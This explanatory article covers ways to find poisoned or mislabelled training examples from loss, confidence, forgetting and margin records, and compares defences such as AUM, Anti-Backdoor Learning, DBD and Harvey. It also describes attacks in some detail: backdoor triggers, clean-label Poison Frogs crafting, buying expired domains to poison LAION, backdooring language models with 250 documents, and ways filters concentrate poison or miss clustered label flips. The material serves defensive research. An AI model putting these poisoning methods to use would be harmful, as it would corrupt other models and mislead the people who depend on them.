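# Using forgetting events, confidence and loss curves to find poisoned training examples

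## What is a poisoned training example, and what can a training run reveal about it?

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. A few dozen altered examples among tens of thousands can be enough, and the model may still score normally on ordinary tests. One way to look for the altered examples is to record how wrong the model is about each example after every pass over the data, then search these records for examples with an unusual history.

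### The vocabulary of training

Most research on this idea concerns supervised classification. Each training example is an input paired with a label from a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph labelled "bird" or a film review labelled "negative". Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 50,000 training examples in ten classes. For each input, the model outputs a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

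The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. It is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's recorded label. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in many small steps to lower the average loss over the training set. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, and one full pass over the dataset is an epoch. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out that examples on which the model does poorly have more influence on these steps, so a hard example can have a large effect on the trained model.

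The loss compares the model's output with the recorded label, which may be wrong. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "bird", its loss is high while the model classifies it as a cat and low once the model has learned to output "bird".

### How outsiders get examples into a training set

Conventional computer security tries to keep outsiders out, but dataset builders often accept data from them, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. An attacker can leave corrupted material on the web for a data-harvesting program to collect, or send it directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. Companies also buy labelled data from crowds of contributors, any of whom may be malicious.

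*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost of such an attack. LAION-400M is a list of web addresses and captions for about 400 million images, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one can serve any picture at the old address with the original caption. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images. Wikipedia snapshots were also vulnerable because they copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker could make a malicious edit just before an article was copied, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even after moderators reverted it. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six added checks that a downloaded file matches the original. They knew of no real attack on a dataset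 of this size.

### Kinds of poison

The simplest way to poison a training example is to flip its label. For example, an attacker might label a review that praises a film "negative" without changing its text. Careless annotators make the same error by accident, so a record of losses cannot show whether a wrong label was deliberate. Large neural networks can also memorise some mislabelled examples without losing accuracy on clean data, as Turner and colleagues note, which limits what an attacker gains by flipping labels alone.

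A backdoor is a planted behaviour in which the model gives the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger is present, and otherwise works normally. The trigger can be a pattern, a word or a sound. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some training inputs and changes their labels to the target class. Turner and colleagues show the standard version, in which pictures of various things have a small black-and-white pattern in the corner and are labelled "bird". *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a text example that starts with a review calling a film "a scattershot affair" but brilliant when it works. The attacker inserts the meaningless token "tq" and sets the label to "negative". Other text attacks insert a whole sentence, such as "I watched this movie", recast the review in a rare grammatical form, or swap words for synonyms. For images, *Backdoor Directions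 in Vision Transformers* (2026) distinguishes local patches, faint patterns blended over the whole picture, and triggers that differ from image to image.

A person looking at a dirty-label picture can see that the label is wrong. Clean-label backdoors avoid this because the label still fits the content. But stamping the corner pattern on real birds labelled "bird" hardly works. When Turner and colleagues tried it at 25% poisoning, only one target class exceeded 50% attack success, because a model can recognise the bird without learning the pattern. They therefore made the birds harder to recognise first, either with small pixel changes chosen to raise another model's loss or by using an image generator to move the picture slightly towards a different class. A person still sees a bird, but the model comes to rely on the pattern. Later attacks need very few poisoned examples. *Try to Poison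 My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a computer-optimised trigger, at a poisoning rate (the share of training examples that are poisoned) of 0.05%. That is 25 images in CIFAR-10, and the trigger then worked 98% of the time.

All these backdoors fire on any input that carries the trigger. A source-specific backdoor, also called partial, fires only when the trigger appears on inputs of one chosen class. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, imagine a face-recognition system that mistakes a crooked system administrator for the chief executive when the trigger is present, but identifies everyone else correctly even with the trigger. Poisoning a single class is not enough to achieve this. When Tang and colleagues put the trigger on 200 traffic-sign images from one class and relabelled them, the trained model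 assigned more than half of all trigger-carrying images to the target class, regardless of their original class. The attacker also has to add cover examples, which are inputs from other classes that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. Gao and colleagues built such a backdoor in CIFAR-10 from airplanes that carried the trigger and the label "automobile" (1% of the data) and cover images from the other classes (2%). The model then classified 96.5% of trigger-carrying airplanes as automobiles, but only 2.3% of trigger-carrying images from other classes. Cover examples complicate detection because the attacker planted them but their labels are correct.

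Some poisons have no trigger at all. In a targeted clean-label attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular input, say a certain photograph of an airplane that should pass as a frog. The attacker takes an ordinary frog picture b, correctly labelled, and looks for a picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the airplane photograph and f(x) is the list of numbers by which a trained network represents x internally. The first term pulls the poison towards the airplane in the network's representation, and the second keeps it looking like the original frog, with β setting the balance. A model that learns to call this region "frog" will then call the airplane a frog too. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), who introduced the method in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, needed a single poison image when the victim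 adapted an existing network, and about 50 when the victim trained the whole network. *MetaPoison* (2020) made targeted clean-label attacks work on networks trained from random starting values, by simulating the victim's training while crafting the poisons. Ordinary test accuracy gives no warning of such an attack, since only the chosen input changes class.

### Log, score, remove, retrain

The case for keeping training records is that poisoned examples behave differently from clean ones while the model trains. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes this observation as a central inspiration for these defences. One plausible explanation for dirty-label poison is that the picture shows one class but is labelled as another, so the model can learn the label only by using the trigger or memorising the example. Either could take less time than learning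 what a bird looks like. There is less reason to expect a difference with clean-label poison, because the content and the label agree.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) apply the basic procedure in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. They train a model on the whole suspect dataset, which includes 250 examples known to be clean. After each epoch, they run every training example through the model without updating it and record the loss. On CIFAR-10, 30 epochs give a table with 50,000 rows and up to 30 columns, since they skip epochs in which the average loss spikes. Each row is one example's loss trajectory. They score each example by the average distance between its trajectory and the 50 most similar trajectories among the known clean examples. They then remove the 40% of examples with the highest scores and train a new model from scratch on the rest.

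Other methods follow the same steps but differ in the details. They may log the probability p instead of the loss, which gives the same information under cross-entropy, or log only whether the prediction was right. Forgetting events, confidence and variability are all scores computed from such logs. Only some methods need trusted examples. The share of examples to remove can be fixed in advance or determined by clustering.

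The defender must control the training run, because someone who downloads a finished model has no log and would have to obtain the data and train again. The run must also last several epochs to produce a trajectory. Gao and colleagues trained for up to 400 epochs, while He and colleagues adapted a language model in three. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models during a one-epoch fine-tuning stage, so a log with one entry per epoch would have held a single number for each example. Most of the added work is computation: an extra pass through the data after every epoch and a second training run at the end.

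Some methods inspect the finished model rather than look for poisoned examples. Neural Cleanse, a well-known one, searches for the smallest pattern that pushes all inputs into a given class, and treats an unusually small pattern as a likely trigger. Gao and colleagues argue that this suits a data supplier badly, because each customer may train a different model that would need its own inspection, whereas one cleaned dataset serves them all. Other methods examine how a trained model represents each training example internally. These can point to individual examples, but they use a snapshot of the model and don't consider the order in which it learned things.

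### Measuring whether a filter worked

A small experiment by Turner and colleagues illustrates how detection is measured. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss of 50,000 other images, 100 of which were dirty-label poison. Flagging the 300 images with the highest loss caught about 20 of the poisoned ones. The detection rate, the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, was about 20%. The false positive rate, the share of clean examples that are flagged, was about 280 out of 49,900, or 0.6%. Precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, was only about 7% despite the low false positive rate, as tends to happen when poison is rare. Terms differ between papers. Gao and colleagues call the detection rate "detection accuracy", and He and colleagues report the share of poisoned examples missed as a "false acceptance rate".

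Two further measures apply to the model trained after filtering. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. For a source-specific backdoor, only inputs from the source class count. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test data. Neither measure is enough on its own to judge a filter. Alex and colleagues planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 at once and tried a filter called Frequency Analysis, which brought the success rate of three of them to zero. But the filter also removed so much data that clean accuracy fell to 9.8%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

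An attack success rate above zero does not prove that a backdoor survives. When He and colleagues added triggers to the inputs of models that had never seen poison, ordinary errors alone produced success rates from 0.4% to 56.5%, depending on the dataset and the trigger. A fair test therefore needs the rate for a model trained without poison as a baseline. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that pairs images with text, includes this baseline by retraining on all the clean examples and none of the poisoned ones.

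A filter's detection rate is a poor guide to how often the attack will succeed after retraining. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of AG News, a set of 108,000 news items, by swapping words for synonyms. A filter called DAN, which compares internal representations with those of clean examples, missed only 1.92% of the poisoned items (about 415), yet the attack still succeeded 94.9% of the time. Their own filter, SEEP, missed 0.62% (about 134), and the success rate fell to 20.1%. The two filters may also have missed different kinds of items, which could explain part of the difference.

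Souly and colleagues give a stronger reason to count the poisoned examples that remain after filtering. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to install this backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an attacker had planted 25,000 such documents, a filter that caught 99% of them would still leave 250.

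## How are forgetting, confidence and variability computed, and do they find wrong labels?

The simplest training log records whether the model predicted each example's given label at each epoch. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) turned such a log into a count in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*. Neural networks tend to forget an old task when they train on a new one. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the same thing happens to single examples within one task, and wrong labels were a side question.

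### Counting forgetting events

A prediction counts as right if it matches the example's recorded label, even if that label is wrong. A learning event is a change from wrong to right between two successive checks of an example, and a forgetting event is a change from right to wrong. An example is unforgettable if the model learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. An example the model never gets right has no forgetting events, but Toneva and colleagues rank it as if the model had forgotten it infinitely often.

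The parameters change with every batch, so counting every forgetting event would require predictions for the whole dataset after every step. Toneva and colleagues instead check an example only when it comes up in a batch, about once an epoch. For each example, the program stores the result of the last check (initially "wrong") and a running count. At each check, it makes a prediction before updating the model, adds one to the count if the last check was right and this one is wrong, and stores the new result. Training needs that prediction anyway, so counting adds almost no computation. The count is a lower bound, because the model can forget an example and relearn it between two checks.

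The share of unforgettable examples varies widely between datasets. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, 91.7% were unforgettable in all five training runs. Scrambling the pixels of every digit in the same way lowered the share to 75.3%. The share was 31.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.6% on CIFAR-100, which spreads 50,000 training images over a hundred classes. One or two forgetting events are therefore no reason to suspect a CIFAR image.

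Forgetting counts are fairly stable across training runs. Toneva and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's starting parameters and the order of its examples. The average correlation between the counts from two runs was 0.89, and totals over five runs correlated at 0.98 with totals over the other five. The ranking of examples settled after about 75 of the 200 epochs. To check how much forgetting happens by chance, they also trained a copy of the network with randomly shuffled updates, and it forgot each example at most twice.

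They then changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The most forgotten examples were ones with changed labels, and none of the changed examples was unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events under their original labels. The unmodified CIFAR-100 data gave a similar result. Its 36 most forgotten images all appear in the training set more than once, under different labels. One picture, for instance, is labeled both "girl" and "baby", so no model can get both right.

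But a high forgetting count has other causes. Heavy pixel noise on 20% of the images produced about the same counts as wrong labels, and the model also often forgot correctly labelled pictures with unusual features. Many of these pictures are worth keeping. When Toneva and colleagues removed blocks of 5,000 examples and retrained, accuracy fell more for blocks with higher forgetting counts, except at the very top of the ranking, where the drop was smaller again. Wrong labels and some of the most useful clean examples therefore have similar counts, and a filter has to set its cutoff between them.

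### Confidence and variability

A yes-or-no log treats a probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99 alike. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, kept the probabilities. Let pₑ be the probability that the model gives to an example's recorded label at the end of epoch e, and let E be the number of epochs. Then

confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability: σ = √[ (1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)² ]

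Confidence and variability are the mean and standard deviation, over the training run, of the probability the model assigns to an example's given label. Correctness, a coarser score, is the share of epochs in which the model predicts that label.

Swayamdipta and colleagues computed the scores for four English text datasets while adapting RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, for five or six epochs. They plotted every example with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical. Most examples had high confidence and low variability, and they call these easy to learn. They call examples with low confidence and low variability hard to learn, and those with high variability ambiguous. The regions have no fixed borders. Variability reaches its highest values at intermediate confidence, partly because the variability of a probability with mean μ cannot exceed √(μ(1−μ)),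 so an example with confidence near 0 or 1 can't vary much.

To test whether hard examples tend to be mislabelled, they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences with a gap and two candidate words to fill it. They chose the examples to flip from the easy region, to avoid labels that were already wrong. After retraining, the flipped examples had lower confidence, and some also had higher variability. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to equal numbers of flipped and clean examples. Using only confidence, it reached an F1 score of 100% on a test set built the same way. F1 combines precision and the detection rate, so 100% means that both are perfect. Using only variability, it scored 70%, hardly better than the 67% it would get by flagging every example, since half of the test set was flipped.

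The perfect score comes from a favourable test, because the flipped examples had been easy and the rest of the data strongly contradicted their new labels. On the original labels, the classifier flagged only 31 WinoGrande examples, and about 15,000 of the more than 500,000 in SNLI, where the label gives the logical relation between two sentences. Two of the researchers relabelled samples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande they judged 67% of the flagged examples mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. The samples were small, but if 13% is roughly right, the classifier found about 20 doubtful WinoGrande examples and missed some 5,000.

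Low confidence is also a sign of honest disagreement among annotators. In the part of SNLI where five annotators labeled each example, they had often disagreed on the examples with low confidence. Variability added little information about agreement beyond what confidence already provided.

### Four examples over six epochs

A hypothetical task with two classes shows how the scores can conflict. A prediction in this task counts as correct when the model gives the recorded label more than half of the probability.

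| Example | Probability of the recorded label, epochs 1–6 | Forgetting events | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, clean | .70 .90 .96 .98 .99 .99 | 0 | .92 | .10 |
| Ambiguous, clean | .30 .70 .40 .80 .45 .90 | 2 | .59 | .22 |
| Mislabelled | .05 .05 .10 .20 .55 .90 | 0 | .31 | .32 |
| Backdoored | .95 .99 .999 .999 .999 .999 | 0 | .99 | .02 |

The only example with any forgetting events is clean. The model learns the mislabelled example's wrong label in the fifth epoch, and the run ends before the model has much chance to forget it. The mislabelled example is therefore unforgettable by Toneva and colleagues' definition. If training had stopped after four epochs, it would have counted as never learned and been placed at the top of their ranking.

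Confidence ranks the mislabelled example last, but its variability depends on when training stops. After four epochs its confidence is .10 and its variability .06, which places it among the hard examples. After six, its variability is the highest of the four and it looks ambiguous. If the model gave its label a probability of .99 for six more epochs, variability would reach .41 and confidence .65, so a long run can also make the example harder to identify by confidence. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that variability from a shortened WinoGrande run correlated strongly with variability from a full one. But most labels in that dataset are correct, so the correlation could stay high even if the few mislabelled examples changed rank.

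The backdoored example, which the model learns quickly through its trigger, has the highest confidence and the lowest variability in the table. A filter that removes low-confidence examples would keep it.

### Forgetting counts against other scores

Maini, Garg and colleagues tested whether the trouble with late-learned labels occurs in real networks in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022). They changed 10% of the labels in five image datasets at random and compared several scores by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled example is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

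| Dataset | Forgetting count | Confidence | Correctness | Second-split forgetting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| EMNIST | 0.386 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Imagenette | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.912 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.865 |

On three of the five datasets the forgetting count did worse than guessing, so mislabelled examples tended to have fewer forgetting events than clean ones. Maini and colleagues suspect that the model often learns wrong labels very late, as in the invented example, and so has little time to forget them. Correctness, which is computed from the same yes-or-no log, did far better. It is higher for examples learned early, whereas the forgetting count leaves out everything before the first correct prediction.

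This seems to contradict Toneva and colleagues, who found wrong labels among the most forgotten examples. The length of training may explain much of the difference. They trained for 200 epochs, while Maini and colleagues stopped after at most 100, or earlier if the network had classified every training example correctly for five epochs. A network that trains longer at a high learning rate (the size of each update) has more chances to forget a wrong label after learning it. Both findings can also be true, because the most forgotten examples can have wrong labels while many other mislabeled examples are rarely forgotten.

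The last column is second-split forgetting time, Maini and colleagues' own score. They split the dataset into two halves, train a network on one half until it classifies every example there correctly, and then continue training on the other half alone. An example's score is the epoch of this second stage after which the network never classifies it correctly again. The network forgets wrongly labelled examples first, because it memorised them against the evidence of similar examples and the second half supplies more of that evidence. It forgets correctly labelled examples of a rare kind much more slowly, since little in the second half contradicts them.

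This helps distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones, since both look hard on scores from ordinary training. When Maini and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 examples that the network had learned last, the retrained model did worse than after random removal. Removing the examples that the network forgot soonest in the second stage improved accuracy when the data contained wrong labels. On film reviews, the ten earliest-forgotten sentences listed in the paper all had wrong labels, including "Lacks depth", which was marked positive. Combining the forgetting time with the time of first learning raised the AUC to 0.958 on CIFAR-10 and 0.926 on CIFAR-100. The result depends on the learning rate in the second stage, because with very small steps the network learns the new half without forgetting the old.

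### Margins and learned detectors

Confidence considers only the recorded label. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, compare that label with its strongest rival. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The margin is the logit of the recorded label minus the largest logit among the other classes, and the area under the margin (AUM) is its average over epochs:

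AUM = (1/T) Σ [ z_label − max z_other ]

where T is the number of epochs. It is negative if the model prefers another class for most of the run. With two classes the margin equals log(p/(1−p)), so the examples in the six-epoch table have AUMs of about 3.2 (easy), 0.5 (ambiguous), −1.2 (mislabelled) and 5.9 (backdoored).

A ranking still needs a cut-off, and the right one varies between datasets. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the clean examples had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues find the cut-off by adding a fake class. For a dataset with N examples and c classes, they:

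1. pick N/(c+1) examples at random and give them the label of the fake class, which corresponds to nothing real;
2. train until the first scheduled drop in the learning rate, before the network has memorised much, and record every AUM;
3. take the 99th percentile of the AUMs in the fake class as the cut-off, and flag every other example at or below it;
4. repeat with a different set of fake-class examples, to cover the ones used up in the first run.

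The network can learn the fake label only by memorising these examples, so they behave like mislabelled ones. The two shortened runs together take about as long as one normal run.

This works well when the wrong labels are chosen at random. Precision and detection rate were both at least 90% at high noise levels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, removing the flagged examples cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. A network trained on only the correctly labelled examples had a test error of 9.7%.

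In *Learning from Training Dynamics*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) replace the hand-made formula with a trained detector. They flip labels in a mostly clean dataset, train a classifier on it, and log the probability it assigns to each example's recorded label after each epoch. They then train a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, to tell from the whole curve whether the label was flipped. A detector trained on CIFAR-100 curves can judge curves from other datasets without further training. An analysis of three correctly detected examples suggested that the detector relies mostly on the first half of the run but also uses the second, where the curves of wrong labels fluctuate more than those of clean ones. The detector still worked when up to about 20% of the supposedly clean starting data already had wrong labels.

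### Results on real label errors

People don't mislabel at random, so good results on random flips may not carry over to real errors. On scraped datasets, where nobody knows which labels are wrong, researchers usually remove the flagged examples, retrain, and check whether accuracy improves. WebVision50 contains about 100,000 web images labeled by search query. AUM flagged 17.8% of them, and removing these raised test accuracy from 78.6% to 80.2%. With Jia and colleagues' detector, test accuracy reached 81.4%. On Clothing100K, a similar set of clothing images, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.5% with AUM and 68.2% with the detector. On ImageNet, which was annotated more carefully, AUM flagged under 3% of the images, and removing them made no real difference.

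The broadest recent comparison is by Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. It covers twelve image and tabular datasets with artificial and real label errors. Each method flags as many examples as there are wrong labels, and the measure is the share of wrong labels it misses. No method won everywhere, but one combination of older ideas was consistently near the top. It first averages the model's probabilities for every class over all epochs, as confidence does for the recorded label, and then applies the margin to the averages:

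score = log(largest average among the other classes) − log(average for the recorded label)

With two classes, this ranks examples in the same order as confidence. With more classes, it can separate examples with equal confidence. Suppose two images both have a confidence of .30. If another class has an average probability of .65 for the first image, that image is probably mislabelled, whereas the second may just be hard to recognise if seven other classes average .10 each.

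Pickler and colleagues also examined whether a model should be used to assess examples it has trained on. Confident learning, a widely used alternative to training logs, avoids this by splitting the data into parts and predicting the labels of each part with a model trained on the others. It then flags an example if the model gives another class a probability that is unusually high for that class. Held-out predictions like these cannot reflect memorised labels, but in the benchmark they did not consistently improve most other methods.

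Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) got less encouraging results in a small comparison on text, *Data filtering methods for training language models*. They used three Russian datasets with whatever errors they already contained, logged ten epochs of training, removed the examples with the lowest confidence, and retrained. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random. The scores below are test F1, averaged over the classes.

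| Dataset (training examples) | No filter | Low confidence removed | Same number removed at random | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts (49,123) | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Acceptability of sentences (8,524) | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.630 | 0.626 |
| Whether one text implies another (2,337) | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.585 | 0.658 |

Filtering by confidence always beat random removal but never beat training on all the data. In the acceptability dataset, 1,160 of the 1,234 removed sentences came from the smaller class, "unacceptable", so the filter may mostly have been removing the harder class. Only confident learning improved on training with all the data, and only on the smallest dataset, where it removed 35% of the examples. Each condition used a fixed random seed, and differences of 0.002 or 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

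Detection can be measured directly on CIFAR-100N, where the true labels are known. The dataset pairs the CIFAR-100 images with labels from human annotators, and 41.3% of those labels are wrong. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.925 and a precision of 84% for confident learning on this set. An audit that examines only the finished model had a slightly lower AUC, 0.912, but a higher precision, 96%. Methods that use training logs therefore have to compete with methods that ignore the order in which examples are learned.

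### Flips that follow a pattern

An attacker who flips labels usually wants a particular mistake, such as birds classified as dogs, and has no reason to spread the new labels over all classes. Pleiss and colleagues tested AUM on similar errors. They ordered the classes and relabeled a fixed share of each class as the next one. With 20% of labels flipped, AUM still had high precision and a high detection rate, and filtering cut the CIFAR-10 test error from 23.7% to 10.3%. At 30% and 40%, the detection rate dropped. At 40%, the error after filtering was 41.3%, only slightly below the 43.7% without filtering. Training with a noise-resistant loss function reached an error of 16.0% on the same data, so the labels still held enough information to learn from.

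A rough calculation shows why the margin fails here. Suppose 40% of the birds have wrong labels and the network cannot distinguish them from the rest, so it gives every bird the same probabilities. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine other classes, each of those classes gets about .04 and "bird" gets .60. The margin is then about 2.6 for a correctly labelled bird and −2.6 for a mislabelled one. If all the wrong labels are "dog", that class gets .40, and the margins shrink to 0.4 and −0.4. An example in the fake class has a margin of around −1.8 in either case. The cut-off therefore catches the scattered errors, whose margins fall below it, but misses the concentrated ones, whose margins are well above it.

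Other scores may work better. Jia and colleagues flipped CIFAR-100 labels only within groups of related classes, as an annotator might confuse two kinds of tree, and their detector beat AUM at every noise level. Pickler and colleagues included flips from each class to a single other class, and their margin on averaged probabilities also ranked near the top on these flips. Both tests imitate careless annotation, but an attacker can also choose which examples to flip, and that choice may matter more than how many are flipped.

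The 2026 audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* shows this problem in a collection of 400,000 documents. The categories never had clear boundaries, so the same kinds of document repeatedly received the same wrong label. A model trained on these labels learned the errors as a pattern and predicted them with confidence. The audit demonstrates that confident learning fails for this reason and argues that AUM and loss-based rankings do too. All of these methods judge labels using a model trained on those same labels, which helps only if most of them are correct. The audit used human reviewers instead.

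An attacker only needs most labels to be wrong within a small group of examples. Someone who relabels every picture of one rare bird as "dog" changes a tiny share of the dataset but leaves the model no correctly labelled picture of that bird to learn from. The model could then learn the false label early and keep it, with high confidence and few forgetting events. Second-split forgetting would probably not help, because a random split puts the same false labels in both halves, and the second stage of training would reinforce them.

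## Why are some poisons learned faster than clean data and others more slowly?

Training records can expose poisoned examples only if the network learns them unusually fast or unusually slowly, and researchers have disagreed about which it does. Some argue that a trigger is a simple, strong feature that always comes with the same label, so the network learns it before it can tell the classes apart. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) builds a defence on this view. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, which Alex and colleagues take to mean that the network learns it more easily. They contrast this with a 2021 paper by Hayase and colleagues, which they say treats poisoned examples as anomalies that conflict with natural features and are therefore harder to learn.

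A defender has to make some assumption about the data. Khaddaj and colleagues show that without information about the structure of the clean data, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature. If every horse picture in a dataset carried the same photographer's watermark, a network might learn the watermark as quickly as a planted trigger.

### Trigger against content

A simplified calculation shows how both views can be right. Take a task with two classes in which each input has one natural feature, of strength 1, that points to its true class. The model gives this feature a weight w. A dirty-label example also carries a trigger of strength s, which has its own weight v. The margin of the recorded label over the other class is w for a clean example. For a poisoned one it is sv − w, because the content still points to the old label. If both weights start at zero and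 a share r of the data is poisoned, the first steps of training raise the two margins in proportion to

clean: (1 − 2r)/2

poisoned: (rs² − (1 − 2r))/2

The model initially learns the poison faster than the clean data if rs² is larger than 2(1 − 2r). With a trigger of strength s = 10 and a poisoning rate of r = 1%, the clean margin starts growing at a rate of 0.49 and the poisoned margin at 0.01, so the poisoned margin hardly changes at first. It catches up later, when the clean examples have a low loss and contribute little to each update. With the same trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%, the clean margin starts growing at 0.40 and the poisoned margin at 4.6.

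Unlike this model, real networks have to build their natural features during training. Recognising a bird takes many layers and many examples, whereas a black-and-white corner patch looks the same every time. This makes the trigger easier to learn, and its advantage should be larger when the clean task is difficult.

### How a filter for wrong labels can concentrate the poison

A filter for wrong labels drops the examples that are hardest to learn, so it keeps any poison that the network learns quickly and raises the poisoning rate by removing clean examples. For example, if 10% of a dataset is poisoned and all the poison is in the easier half, dropping the harder half leaves a training set that is 20% poisoned.

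*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) tested an earlier defence called DBD, which treats poisoned examples as label noise. DBD trains a network on the images without their labels, then measures the loss on the given labels and keeps the half of the data with the lower loss as clean. In the test on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, 10% of the images were poisoned with a patch. The half that DBD discarded contained only 0.45% of the poisoned images. The half it kept was 19.9% poisoned, and the attack succeeded every time.

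On CIFAR-10, the same rule put 85% of the patch-poisoned images in the discarded half, so the wrong labels did make the poison look hard there. The training without labels may explain this, since a network that already has good features for birds and dogs will have a high loss on a dog labelled "bird". Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the failure on Tiny-ImageNet to the difficulty of learning its clean features. But DBD also worked poorly against other triggers on CIFAR-10. When the attacker blended a second image faintly over the whole picture, the discarded half held only 42% of the poison, less than a random half would.

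### Isolating the fastest examples

Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for poison among the easiest examples instead. Li and colleagues describe training on poisoned data as two tasks, a clean one and a backdoor one, and exploit two weaknesses of the backdoor task: the network learns it quickly, and it is tied to one target class. Their defence has two stages:

1. Train on all the data for 20 epochs and isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
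2. Continue training, but raise the loss on the isolated examples while lowering it on the rest.

On CIFAR-10, the isolated set has 500 images. If 5,000 images are poisoned, at least 4,500 of them stay in the ordinary training data. The method needs only a small set that is nearly all poison, because the isolated images carry the same trigger as the ones it missed. Raising the loss on the isolated images weakens the link between that trigger and the target class.

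The first stage also modifies the loss to make the fast examples easier to find. The modified loss is sign(L − γ) · L, where L is the ordinary loss and γ is a chosen threshold. When an example's loss falls below γ, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps the loss of most clean examples near γ, while the loss of examples that the network learns very quickly can still fall well below it.

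The code page for *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports an attack success rate of 3.0% and a clean accuracy of 86.1% for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Wressnegger later got less favourable results with a larger network, ResNet18. Across six attacks, the average success rate was 11.2%, and average clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 88.5%. WaNet, which uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger, had a success rate of 55.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the method stopped five of the attacks, but the blended-image attack still had a success rate of 99.99%.

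Alex and colleagues found the second stage unstable, so they tested the selection rule alone by removing the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retraining from scratch. Most of their attacks poisoned only 1% of CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the filter reduced the patch attack's success rate only from 92.9% to 92.4%, and an attack that blended random noise over the images still succeeded 99.9% of the time. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, the filter cut the patch attack's success rate from 90.4% to 2.0%. The full method uses the isolated examples differently, so these results don't count against it, but they show that low loss was a useful sign of patch poison on GTSRB and not on CIFAR-10.

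### Harvey

A single selection of easy examples always includes clean ones, because the network also learns some ordinary pictures quickly. Zhao and Wressnegger's own defence, Harvey, repeats the selection and trains a network to be as good at the backdoor, and as bad at the clean task, as possible. It works in four stages:

1. Train a network on all the data for 20 epochs and take the half with the lowest loss as the first suspect set.
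2. Start a new network. In each round, train it on the suspects for 10 epochs, then spend one epoch raising its loss on examples that the previous split judged clean. Split the whole dataset again with this network, and use the half of the new suspects with the lowest loss for the next round.
3. After the last round, use the network from the first round to check the remaining suspects, and return those that it fits badly to the clean set.
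4. Train the final model on the clean set alone.

The third stage is needed because the last network is so biased towards the backdoor that it also fits ordinary pictures of the target class. If the target is "bird", most ordinary bird pictures are also marked as suspect.

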